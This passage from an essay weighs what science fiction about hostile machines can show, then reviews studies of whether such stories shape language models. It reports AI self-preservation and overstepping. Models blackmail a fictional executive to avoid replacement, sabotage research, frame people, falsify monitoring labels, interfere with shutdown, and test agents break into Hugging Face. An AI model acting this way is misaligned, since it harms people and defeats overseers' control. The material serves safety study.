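The author's control over what happens weakens all these devices. Shelley has Victor break his promise, so the creature never has to keep its own. Asimov has Cutie hold the beam steady, which makes Powell's trust look wise. Clarke gives a second computer on Earth the same psychosis as HAL. In a real inquiry, a second case like this would be valuable evidence, but a novelist can simply invent one.

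The eleven stories in which something goes wrong also aren't independent trials, because some of them draw on earlier ones. Adam Link reads *Frankenstein*, Asimov read about Adam Link, and Forster acknowledged his debt to Butler. But an author can't decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Calvin's argument about the falling weight depends on the wording of the shortened First Law, so readers can check it whatever Asimov wanted them to think.

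Drama also favours conflict, and a character like Sulla, who types letters and wants nothing, offers little of it. Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies ideas about AI, says in the University of Cambridge's article that dystopia dominates fiction about AI and "can be fun". The Royal Society, which published the findings of four workshops held in Cambridge and London in 2017 and 2018, similarly says that the prevalent stories about AI tend towards utopian or dystopian extremes.

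This bias can carry over into work based on the stories. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce writing, to derive rules of conduct for robots from science fiction. The model produced this rule from *R.U.R.*: "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." The researchers treat the exception as a loophole and expect such rules from a genre full of conflict. Someone writing rules for an ordinary factory robot would probably not think to give it a right to self-defense.

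Still, the conflict a plot needs doesn't have to come from a robot. In "Robbie" the conflict is between parents who disagree about their daughter's robot nursemaid. The need for drama explains why few plays are only about contented robots, but not why so many writers chose revolt.

### Larger counts of stories

Eleven works can't show how often writers imagine a revolt, especially when they were chosen because something goes wrong between people and their creations. They are also a narrow group, since ten are by men and all but *R.U.R.* first appeared in English.

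Patricia Warrick's *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980) covers 225 stories and novels about robots and computers from 1930 to 1977, a period that includes six of the eleven. As Siglé explains, Warrick sorts them by the kind of system they depict. Closed systems follow the model of classical mechanics, and many of the stories about them are dystopian. Open systems resemble living things and can grow more complex, while isolated systems are an ideal that doesn't exist in the real world. Because these categories describe how a system works, they don't show how many stories feature mistreated robots and how many feature badly instructed ones.

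A survey from 2019 sorted stories by what people want and fear. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and grouped the ideas in them into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- Immortality, or a much longer life, with the fear of losing one's identity (inhumanity)
- Ease, or a life free of work, with the fear of becoming redundant (obsolescence)
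- Gratification, or having one's desires met, with the fear that people will no longer need each other (alienation)
- Dominance, or power over others, with the fear that AI will turn on us (uprising)

Whether people get the hope or the fear in each pair depends on whether they control the machines. *Colossus* fits the last pair, dominance and uprising, well because a weapon built for dominance ends up giving the orders. "With Folded Hands" fits ease and obsolescence. *R.U.R.* fits less neatly because Domin hoped for ease and got an uprising, which belong to different pairs, although governments helped cause the uprising by arming the robots for their wars.

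The four pairs are categories and don't measure how often each theme appears, so they don't show that a quarter of the 300 works are about revolts. The 300 works also include more than stories. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal describe the scheme as a claim about Western narratives in English. Reviews in History notes the same restriction in *AI Narratives*, a sixteen-chapter collection on fiction about intelligent machines. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata*, an article in the journal AI & Society, responds to the four pairs with a gendered reading. Gratification is an obvious place to start such a reading, because it depends on whose desires the machine is meant to satisfy.

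Cave and colleagues also surveyed an online panel of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about the eight ideas. Obsolescence was the best known, at 55%, and 44% had heard of uprising. But the survey described uprising as the idea that AI might make computers "more powerful than us", which doesn't require hostility and would include Butler's contented machines. The 44% therefore doesn't measure how many people knew a story about a robot revolt.

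*SciFi-Benchmark* has a much longer list of 824 works, including 95 scientific books. Without processing the original works, the researchers asked a language model to list those in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, recall the key moments, describe what the machine did and invent alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. Asking for ethical and unethical decisions favours stories with a moral crisis, so even this list can't show how often fictional robots simply do their jobs.

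Three people then judged the possible answers to 51 of the questions. Among the answers on which all three agreed, the machines in the original works had done what people wanted 21.2% of the time. That percentage is based on very few decisions. If each question supplies at most one original decision, it must be 7 out of 33, because no other fraction with a denominator of 51 or less rounds to 21.2%.

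The 51 questions come from *2001*, *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's nonfiction book about the risks of advanced AI. Three of these works are in the table above, so the score isn't an independent check on the table. Many questions also begin after the machine has reached a terrible conclusion, such as that humanity is the greatest threat to the planet. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the small number of judges. They add that writers have to make stories interesting enough to sell, which may draw attention away from more mundane dangers.

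A separate count in the same paper bears more closely on causes. A language model tagged the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. Misinterpreted directives were the most common, at 14.8%, followed by conflicting goals at 11.9%, while self-preservation made up only 5.1%. This roughly matches the table, where faulty instructions are the most common cause. Mistreatment isn't among the ten most common tags, which is surprising in a genre with so many abused robots. But those ten add up to only 68.5%, so resentment of it could be spread over many rarer tags.

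The model also makes mistakes about motives. Sermanet and colleagues point out that in *The Terminator*, the defence computer Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat to itself, but in the model's version it launches the missiles to protect the planet's future. That turns self-preservation into an assigned goal carried too far. In the question based on *2001*, HAL explains that it killed Poole to safeguard the mission, though the film's only evidence for that motive is what HAL tells Bowman. If the model made similar changes when it assigned the tags, some of the machines it counted as misreading their orders may have had an agenda of their own.

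## The stories as evidence: what scientists and critics made of them

Scientists cited these stories decades before anyone tried to count them. They used them to illustrate points they had argued for separately, to supply premises their arguments lacked, or to give warnings. A simple way to tell an illustration from a premise is to check whether the argument still works without the story.

### Turing borrows a prediction from Butler

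English newspapers mentioned Frankenstein in November 1946, when they first reported that scientists were building an "electronic brain". Alan Turing, the mathematician whose plans led to those reports, preferred Butler. His mother remembered Butler's *Erewhon* as a favourite of his late teens and thought it might have started him thinking about an intelligent machine.

Turing cited the novel in a 1951 talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". His argument runs as follows:

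1. Suppose that intelligent machines are a genuine possibility.
2. Once machines begin to think, they will soon outstrip human powers.
3. They will not die, and they can sharpen their wits by talking to each other.
4. So people should expect the machines "to take control" sooner or later, and here Turing cites *Erewhon*.

The first three steps of Turing's argument don't need Butler's novel, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. A machine that thinks better than its owner still needs some way to gain control. The philosopher in *Erewhon* predicts that machines will gain control because people come to depend on them, even if the machines aren't clever. Turing took this prediction but left out the dependence that explains it, so *Erewhon* fills a gap in his argument.

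He avoided the problem by making a weaker claim in a BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, he said, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He needed only the first two steps to reach that conclusion. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote".

Readers disagree about how serious Turing was in these passages, as they do about Butler. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the passages in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff", while the philosopher Diane Proudfoot read them as gentle mockery with a serious edge. Turing was certainly serious in his 1950 paper on thinking machines when he criticized what he called the "heads in the sand" objection. According to this objection, thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible.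 It would be the same mistake to conclude that a story can't come true because its ending is frightening.

Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, had already cited *Erewhon* against Turing in a letter to The Times in 1949. He suggested that even materialists might have to guard themselves, like the Erewhonians, against "the possible hostility of the machines". Trethowan added the hostility himself, since Butler's machines are not hostile. The mistake is easy to make if one remembers that the Erewhonians destroyed their machines but forgets why.

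### Wiener and the literal-minded wish

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), drew on older tales. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considers machines that learn to play games by keeping score, and imagines one that learns to fight a war in the same way. If the rules for victory don't match what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules while sacrificing everything else, including national survival. Wiener compares this to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice and his broom. He concludes that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

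The broom is both an illustration and a warning here, but the war machine would make the point without it. Goethe's apprentice has plenty of time and lacks only the right word, whereas Wiener gives another reason why people might be unable to interfere. In a passage that IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) quotes, he says that because people act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". His example is a driver who sees the danger too late to stop the car.

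Wiener returned to the apprentice in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) and discussed him alongside "The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 story by W. W. Jacobs in which Mr White wishes on a dried paw for two hundred pounds. The next day, a man from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the young man and that the firm is offering two hundred pounds in compensation. Wiener's lesson is that magic grants exactly what people ask for, whether or not they meant it, and he expected automatic machines to do the same.

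Jacobs's story fits this lesson less well than the broom does. White's wish left open many harmless ways to get the money, such as a legacy or a lucky bet, and the paw chose a cruel one. Jacobs explains that the holy man who enchanted the paw wanted to show that people who interfere with fate do so to their sorrow. A machine that merely took the wish literally would have no preference for cruelty. It might still cause the son's death if that were the easiest way to get the money, because nothing in the wish ruled it out, and this is enough for Wiener's purpose.

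His third tale, from the *Thousand and One Nights*, fits worst. A fisherman frees a genie who has spent centuries in a sealed vessel and has sworn to kill whoever lets him out. Like Frankenstein's creature, the genie has a grievance and his own aims. More careful wording would not have helped the fisherman, who survives by tricking the genie back inside.

Teachers still use these tales. Rose-Hulman's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a set of class slides on Wiener's 1960 paper, includes a question for students about when the use of AI resembles "The Monkey's Paw". The slides also quote his principle that disaster is to be expected "wherever two agencies essentially foreign to each other are coupled" for a common purpose. This principle is too sweeping, since a horse and its rider are foreign to each other and most rides end safely. But the rider can pull on the reins,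 and Wiener was worried about machines that people can't stop in time.

### Good gives science fiction the credit

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good calls the result an "intelligence explosion". He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

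He adds that people seldom make this point outside science fiction, and that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". He names no story, and his argument doesn't depend on the remark. He is acknowledging that storytellers made the point first, and he is right, since the machines in Fowler Wright's "Automata" were designing their own offspring in 1929.

The weak point is the proviso. A machine that will honestly explain how to control it is already under control, at least in the way that matters most, and people would need some other means of knowing that the explanation was honest. Victor Frankenstein had the same difficulty, because the only creature he could consult about the risks of making another was the one that wanted a mate. Good's paper sets the problem out in a sentence and leaves it there. (He later advised Kubrick on *2001*.)

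### Why a story is not a sample

Turing, Wiener and Good made their own arguments, but many people who bring up killer robots have none. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, objected to this habit in 2007. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he reports that more than half the time, when he raised the subject of advanced AI, the first response was a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. The entry *generalization from fictional evidence* on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appears, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003.

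Part of the objection is that storytellers choose plots that are interesting, even when other outcomes are more likely. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. Such an ending may be more likely than a heroic victory over robot soldiers, but it would be dull to watch.

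Correcting for audiences' tastes wouldn't be enough, though, because a storyteller has to choose a single course of events. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes, but a novelist has to decide what happens, even when the characters don't know. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero, boarding an alien ship, carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%.

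He then turns to the cost of all that detail. Suppose that a scenario as particular as *The Matrix* is a 100-bit proposition, in the sense that its odds before any evidence are about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds:

- After 98 bits, the odds are 2⁹⁸ to 2¹⁰⁰, or 1 to 4.
- After nine more bits, they are 128 to 1.

Nearly all the evidence is needed to make the scenario worth considering, and only a little to confirm it. Someone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped the first 98 of the 100 bits of evidence required. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but the reasoning holds for any long list of details.

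Yudkowsky thinks people commit the fallacy without believing the film. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Yet people ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in The Terminator?" as if they were citing a historical precedent from another planet. Yudkowsky caught himself doing the same thing. When someone cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that brain implants wouldn't increase intelligence much, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then remembered that the character wasn't real.

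The objection is right about likelihood. Three novels about murderous computers don't make a murderous computer more probable, and the revolt in *R.U.R.* requires synthetic flesh, a lovesick physiologist and the end of human births, each of which would need its own evidence. The objection is weaker against a mechanism that rests on few assumptions and hardly needs a plot, such as the idea that people may come to depend on machines they would rather do without.

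People can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing an idea because a novelist thought of it first. One commenter on the essay had given talks about self-replicating killing machines in space, and noticed that some listeners stopped taking the danger seriously because it reminded them of science fiction.

### Evidence and insight

Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, replied in 2010 with *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, which accepts that fiction provides little evidence but argues that it can provide insight. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no use for insight because it would already have considered every hypothesis, but people overlook some. Dai says that one main form of insight is a hypothesis that a person had never considered and that deserves more than a negligible probability. He credits a single novel from 1992 with several such hypotheses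 that influenced his life.

This reply fits Yudkowsky's arithmetic. If the hard part is finding an idea worth testing, a story that suggests one has helped, though the idea still has to be tested. How much it helps depends on whether the idea holds without the story's inventions. "With Folded Hands" relies on rhodomagnetism, a fictional force, but a machine can have a reason to resist being switched off without it.

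A story can also expose a mistaken assumption. Asimov's engineers thought they could safely cut half of the First Law, and Calvin's example of the falling weight showed that they were wrong. Readers can see the mistake without a real robot, just as a physicist can learn something by imagining an elevator in free fall.

A comment on a later forum post, *Learning from counterfactuals*, proposes treating fictional evidence like real evidence, as long as readers are clear about what it is evidence of. *R.U.R.* is poor evidence about artificial workers but good evidence of what a Prague playwright and his audience found believable in the early 1920s. Science fiction critics often begin with what a story shows about its author and audience.

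### Hermann: the robots are about us

In "Artificial intelligence in fiction" (2021), the political scientist Isabella Hermann argues that science fiction is drama for a human audience and was never meant to forecast or assess technology. Writers make their machines humanlike and independent to serve the drama, whatever real machines can do. She reads such machines as metaphors for social and political questions. People who take them literally get a distorted picture of the technology and overlook its actual risks, which in her view include surveillance, discrimination, exploitation and manipulation by companies and governments.

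The history of these works supports her first claim. Čapek said he was more interested in men than in robots, Melville put manacles on a bell-ringer while slavery was legal in much of his country, and New York's critics and union journalists saw their own dispute in *R.U.R.* But a story can be about both society and machines. Busman's point about runaway demand applies just as well to a real product when *R.U.R.* is read as a play about labour.

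Her claim about distraction is harder to establish, because it would require evidence that people who think about robot revolts pay less attention to surveillance. Some of these stories also depict the risks she lists. Williamson's humanoids, for example, are a commercial service, and one of them looks forward to a time when everybody is "completely supervised". A reader who took that literally would be ready to worry about companies that watch and steer people.

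It has also become harder to separate present risks from imagined ones. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack does not fit easily on a list of things that companies and governments do to people with AI, because OpenAI had not meant it to happen. Hermann is still right that fiction's humanoid, conscious machines are poor guides, since the agents weren't humanoid and the attack can be explained without supposing that they were conscious.

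### Indifference, hatred and too much care

Critics also say the stories get the motive wrong. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 paper that an AI would neither hate you nor love you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only aim is to make paperclips, and which does so until it has used up everything else, including people. A commenter on Dai's post says that the difference between the Terminator and the paperclip maximizer is the difference between storytelling and serious analysis.

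This is a fair criticism of AM, but it doesn't apply to several of the best-known works in the tradition. Goethe's broom would have drowned the apprentice without noticing him. In 1863, Butler ruled out malice by giving his machines no passions or wants.

Yet Butler's and Williamson's stories both differ somewhat from the paperclip story. Butler expected machines to look after people instead of using them up. The danger came from people's own purchases, so the machines' indifference hardly mattered. Williamson's humanoids are even less indifferent. They think about people all the time, and they take away a man's hammer because he might hit his thumb. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would be safer in one respect, since it would have no interest in whether Underhill was happy.

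The two dangers call for different remedies. If machines ignored human welfare, a maker could try to add it to their aims. Sledge did that, and the trouble in Two Rivers follows from how he described welfare. The humanoids could still reasonably be called indifferent, because they care about safety and contentment as their directive defines them and not about what Underhill wants. In that broader sense, "indifference" covers any badly chosen aim, and Williamson had already warned of it in 1947.

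The paperclip maximizer is also a story, in which someone gives a machine a foolish order with terrible results. Yudkowsky's objection to using fiction as evidence therefore applies to it as much as to *The Terminator*. It has fewer details that need justifying, and nobody treats it as a precedent, but it isn't evidence that such a machine is likely.

### A true story that grew in the telling

The science writer Amanda Gefter argues in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) that stories in which AI develops a will to survive, grabs resources and manipulates people reveal more about us than about language models. Her thesis is close to Hermann's.

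She begins with an anecdote that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on two television programmes and in the New York Times. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had to solve a captcha, one of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It failed, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. The presenter of one programme called this terrifying, and the audience of the other gasped.

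Gefter calls the anecdote "wildly misleading" and checks it against transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The researchers had suggested the site and passed the messages on, so GPT-4 did less by itself than Harari implied. Unlike *The Terminator*, the anecdote describes a real event, but the retelling resembled a plot because it left out how the researchers set the event up. Even in Harari's version, the testers assigned the puzzle that GPT-4 gave the false answer to solve, and nothing in the anecdote points to an agenda of its own.

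Her thesis is persuasive about the will to survive, since a good story needs a character who has one, but machines could still behave as the tales describe. The humanoids resisted Sledge for reasons other than survival, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face three months after her essay did go after resources that nobody had given them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their test was being scored. That resembles Wiener's war machine, which wins on points, far more than it resembles AM. Melville's magistrates sank their machine, but METR's investigators could read what the agents had written to each other, which makes the attack better evidence than any novel.

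### Vance's Frankenstein

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for regulation and slower AI development. Jacob Coxon, one of his researchers, had just quit, warning that AI could kill everyone. Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, says Coxon admitted that specific scenarios were very hard to convey. A familiar story can take their place, and the American vice president, J. D. Vance, supplied one at a summit in Los Angeles.

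Headlines had Vance telling the companies not to build Frankenstein and then ask for regulation. The Tribune's *Don't build "Frankenstein" and then ask for government regulation* quotes separate remarks. In the first, he said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." If it was too late for that, he wanted the companies to build a defence. He later added that anyone who was going to create Frankenstein should not "come to the government and say, 'We need regulation.'" Instead, he said, they should stop and give other businesses the tools to protect themselves. NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* has the same wording, but it printed the same agency copy, so Digi24's closely matching translation is better corroboration.

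Vance followed popular usage in giving the creature its maker's name. He also attributed the phrase "we've built Frankenstein" to AI developers, though the agency report quotes none of them saying it. He uses the novel as a one-word warning, not as evidence about AI or a step in an argument, and because he phrased the warning as a condition, he didn't have to say whether he thought the danger was real. Even so, Digi24 saw a break with President Trump, who had that week dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, was less impressed, calling it a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism.

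Shelley's plot supports half of Vance's advice. Victor does stop when he tears up the female creature, and Vance's call for companies to look inward suits a novel about a maker's responsibility. But the book is a poor argument for staying away from the government. Victor knows who killed William but says nothing at Justine's trial because he expects the court to think him mad, and she is executed. He goes to a magistrate in Geneva only after Elizabeth's murder, which is too late. The magistrate listens politely but doubts that anyone could catch such a creature.

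Vance used the image again in October. According to 72news.ru's *Вэнс сравнил ажиотаж вокруг ИИ с пандемией коронавируса* (2026), which cites the Russian agency TASS, he told NBC that AI's creators had let Frankenstein's monster loose and now wanted the state to help. This wording is translated back from Russian, so it can't be relied on for his exact English. He also said the developers should bear the main responsibility for regulation.

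*R.U.R.* would have suited the quarrel better than *Frankenstein*, because Victor works alone, while Domin runs a company and can't simply stop when his shareholders and customers want more robots. In the week of Vance's speech, Trump predicted that AI would be the greatest engine of economic growth in history, bigger than oil or gold. But Rossum's company has no competitors, so the play is not the closest match for the problem Sam Altman of OpenAI was complaining about, according to Digi24, which was that firms would slow down only if the others did. Butler's mill owner is closer, because he may lose his trade if he refuses the better engine.

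## What language models learn from stories about hostile machines

Adam Link read *Frankenstein*, understood why people feared him and gave up revenge. Language models train on *Frankenstein* too, along with a great deal of other fiction about created beings, and some researchers worry that this makes them more likely to turn on people. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* explains the worry and names *I, Robot* and *2001* among the possible culprits. (Asimov's book is an odd choice, since its robots hardly ever attack anybody.) The reasoning goes roughly like this:

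1. A language model learns to continue a text in ways that are typical of its training text.
2. That training text includes many scenes in which people try to switch off an AI and it resists.
3. Developers tell the model that it is an AI and give it a job, such as handling a company's email.
4. If the model finds a message about its own shutdown, its situation resembles those scenes.
5. It continues as the stories do, by resisting.

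A language model might learn to act like the hostile machines in stories, even if it doesn't dread disconnection as HAL does in Clarke's novel. Researchers call this idea self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned AI is one that acts against what its developers or users intend. Radius gave a similar explanation for the robots' revolt when he told Alquist to read history.

The fifth step is the doubtful one, because the training text also describes many obedient machines, and developers train models further before releasing them. But a small experiment described in Transformer shows that the mechanism is possible. Researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Answering in German is very different from resisting shutdown. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind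 researcher who studies the question, calls self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These are small models by current standards. Each trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the main versions differed in what they read about AI:

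- One read ordinary web text.
- One read web text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL.
- One read ordinary web text plus about 1% of documents in which an AI chooses a misaligned action.
- One read ordinary web text plus about 1% of documents in which an AI considers such an action and chooses the aligned one.

Other language models wrote the extra documents in the form of research papers, news articles, science fiction passages, film summaries and so on.

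The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers in which the model picks the misaligned action. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers kept the situations in the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them.

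| What the model read | Covered questions | Held-back questions | Covered questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is the clearest result. A similar fall on the held-back questions suggests that the model did more than memorise answers. Much of the benefit remained after later training, in which all the models learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The last column gives the scores when the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that instruction, the model trained on text about aligned AI scored 13%, and the one trained on ordinary text scored 35%.

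The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Guessing between two options would score 50% on average, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. Always picking the first option would also score 50%, because the researchers asked each question in both orders. Tice and colleagues report that the model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position, so some of the gap between it and the filtered model may come from the order of the answers.

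Timing also matters. When the researchers added the misaligned documents only in a short stage at the end of the initial training, the score rose to 74%, well above chance. After later training it was still 43%, compared with 34% for a model trained only on ordinary text and 21% for one trained on misaligned documents from the beginning. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to correct.

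They varied writing about AI in general. The extra documents came to 5.5 billion tokens, equal to some 55,000 books the length of *Frankenstein* if that novel is about 100,000 tokens long.

A side experiment used only benign fiction. The researchers added a loyal AI companion to *Huckleberry Finn* and other old books, and separately trained a model on nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being known only by an invented symbol. Both sets worked much less well than the documents written for the test, possibly because much of a story is plot and scenery. The test documents also closely resembled the questions. The researchers never added or removed hostile stories alone, so the experiment can't show how much those stories contribute.

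### Blackmail at a fictional company

The second study began with a model whose behavior closely resembled a film scene. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described tests in which models from several developers handled the email of a fictional company. The model learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. In the main version, its instructions are to serve American interests, which the company is about to stop putting first. The researchers wrote the emails so that honest persuasion looked hopeless.

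In 100 runs for each model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes of such behaviour: Claude's later training may have rewarded it by mistake, training for other skills may have spilled over into it, or safety training may have left a gap. They now think the gap is largely responsible. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, without the email accounts and other tools that the tests provided. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave from its original training text.

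One of their tests, a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, supports this. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character, which left the model freer to follow other expectations when it played a different one.

They also tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three tests, which involve blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

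| Extra training | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI passing up a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's ethical reasons | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| Examples of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice worked with only 3 million tokens, about 1/28 the size of the larger set, even though the AI in those examples is never in danger. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude.

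The researchers also had a model write fiction about AIs that follow those principles. Training on 14 million tokens of it reduced misaligned behaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, training on similar stories and a large set of documents about the principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents made rates 1.3 to 3 times lower than using the documents alone. Many of these stories showed an AI staying calm in a hard conversation or setting sensible limits. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether showing this behaviour matters, or whether any stories about kind AIs would work.

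Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. This success is narrow, because Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test after training on similar scenes, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. In July 2026, Anthropic published four further case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers.

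### Was science fiction the source?

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories". They measured the blackmail and the effects of the remedies, but they inferred the role of science fiction without running an experiment that removed it from the training text.

Anthropic's other statements are less specific. In the shorter account, the company blames the original training and doesn't mention science fiction. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company said on X that it believed the cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival. That would include news articles, forum arguments and research papers as well as novels. Research had probably influenced Claude this way before. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported that Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of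 a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had read published transcripts from an experiment on deception.

A remedy can work by teaching a model something new, whatever caused the original problem. So the success of the benevolent stories doesn't prove that hostile stories caused the blackmail, just as the success of the advice doesn't prove that bad advice caused it.

### Other reasons a model might resist

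A model might resist shutdown simply because it has a job to finish, as Williamson's humanoids did. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article expects real machines to resist for the same reason as fictional ones. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), tests by Palisade Research found that several models interfered with shutdown so they could complete a task.

The blackmail tests give this explanation mixed support. In one version, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails said that its replacement would have the same priorities. GPT-4.1, which had blackmailed in 80% of runs, stopped entirely, as one would expect if it had been acting to achieve its goal. But Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs. Some models said they didn't believe the emails about the replacement, so even this result doesn't prove that they were trying to save themselves. A different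 test guaranteed that the model would keep running, so fear of shutdown can't explain why every model leaked secrets, at least occasionally, to a rival company that shared its goal.

Anthropic concedes that mentioning the affair so close to the shutdown may also have encouraged blackmail through a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act must later go off. The models would still be imitating fiction, but they would be following how plots work rather than how fictional machines behave. The affair was not enough by itself, since no model resorted to blackmail when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals.

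When Claude Opus 4 had to decide whether the situation was real, it blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This difference seems to be inconclusive evidence that the model wasn't just making up a story, because a character in a story would also say that its situation was real, and a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what produces its behaviour.

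The model may also have been imitating people. Employees in fiction and in the news use secrets to keep their jobs, and a model trained on such accounts could learn the behavior without any stories about robots.

Models may also learn self-preservation in later training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on single questions and answers, some of which said that shutdown would lose useful context and unfinished work. The models then argued for their own continuation in longer conversations about shutdown and replacement. So a model can learn self-preservation from material other than stories, although this doesn't show that Claude did. Kutasov and colleagues think later training didn't cause the blackmail, because misaligned behaviour kept falling during that training. But they ran only a reduced version that concentrated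 on safety, which is a poor test of whether training for other skills had encouraged the blackmail.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* doubts that the effect matters much in practice. The group has a stake in the answer, since critics had said its own scenario about dangerous AI was helping to cause what it warned against. It argues that such text must be very prominent in training to have an effect, and that even simple later training removes the effect, as happened in an experiment on models that cheat to earn rewards. The results from Tice and colleagues support the claim about prominence, because misaligned documents did most harm when they came last. They give less support to the claim about later training, which left that model at 43%.

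### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could adapt the method of Tice and colleagues by training several otherwise identical models, each without one kind of text:

- fiction about hostile AIs
- factual writing about AIs that misbehave
- fiction and news about people who use blackmail

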